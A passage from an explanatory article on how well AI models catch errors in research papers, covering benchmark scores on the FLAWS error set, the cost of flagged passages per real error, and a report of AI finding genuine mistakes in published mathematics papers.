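| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
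| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

GPT-5 found 39.1% of the errors in a set from which the team had removed the easy ones, so this figure does not estimate how many errors it would catch in a typical paper. The filter may also have lowered GPT-5's score in particular, because another copy of GPT-5 had already removed the GPT-5-planted errors that it could find. GPT-5 found only 30.9% of the remaining errors of that kind, compared with 44.0% of those planted by Gemini.

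The errors GPT-5 planted were harder for every critic to catch. This looks like another case of stronger models making subtler mistakes, but Xi and colleagues caution that GPT-5 may simply have filtered its errors more thoroughly. Their results cannot separate the two explanations.

The last column indicates how much work is left for a human reader. GPT-5 flagged about 850 passages per 100 papers and found 39 planted errors, or one for every 22 passages. The other critics flagged between 19 and 25 passages per error. So GPT-5 found twice as many errors as Gemini largely because it flagged more than twice as many passages.

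Some of the other passages may have pointed to genuine faults that the original reviewers missed, and several could concern the same problem. The critics were also told to give a ranked list of up to ten passages, which probably encouraged them to include doubtful ones.

### Real errors in published papers

A critic that reports only what it can demonstrate may find fewer errors but waste much less of a reader's time. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, October 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. Some of the theorems, as stated, had counterexamples.

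One of the papers was Castillo-Ramirez's own, published in 2023. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged an incorrect description of the kernels of certain transformations in the proof of one theorem, and wrote that the theorem still seemed to hold with the right description. A co-author had independently noticed the same mistake a few months earlier.

The results differ greatly from those in *FLAWS*, but the two are not directly comparable because Castillo-Ramirez chose papers from familiar research areas, used newer models and did not follow a fixed procedure. Error recall is also unknown, because nobody searched the remaining papers for mistakes the AI had missed.

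Critics miss many errors even when researchers know which errors a paper contains. GPT-5.4 mini did so with the author-corrected mathematics papers that Barkallah and colleagues collected. These errors occurred naturally, unlike those in *FLAWS*, and nobody had removed the easy cases. The sample may still be unusual, since authors correct only the errors that someone notices.

Some limits from 2024 and 2025 no longer hold. Chat models failed almost completely on olympiad proofs, but recent reasoning critics do not, and Castillo-Ramirez's results show that AI can now find real mistakes that peer reviewers missed. The scores in *FLAWS* and VerifierBench are also dated. Those critics were released before GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, and newer models may well miss fewer errors.

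Castillo-Ramirez suggests that journals run an AI check when authors submit a paper and have referees examine any concrete objections. This would make good use of critics that can give a counterexample. But the absence of objections would not show that a paper is correct, as Castillo-Ramirez warns.
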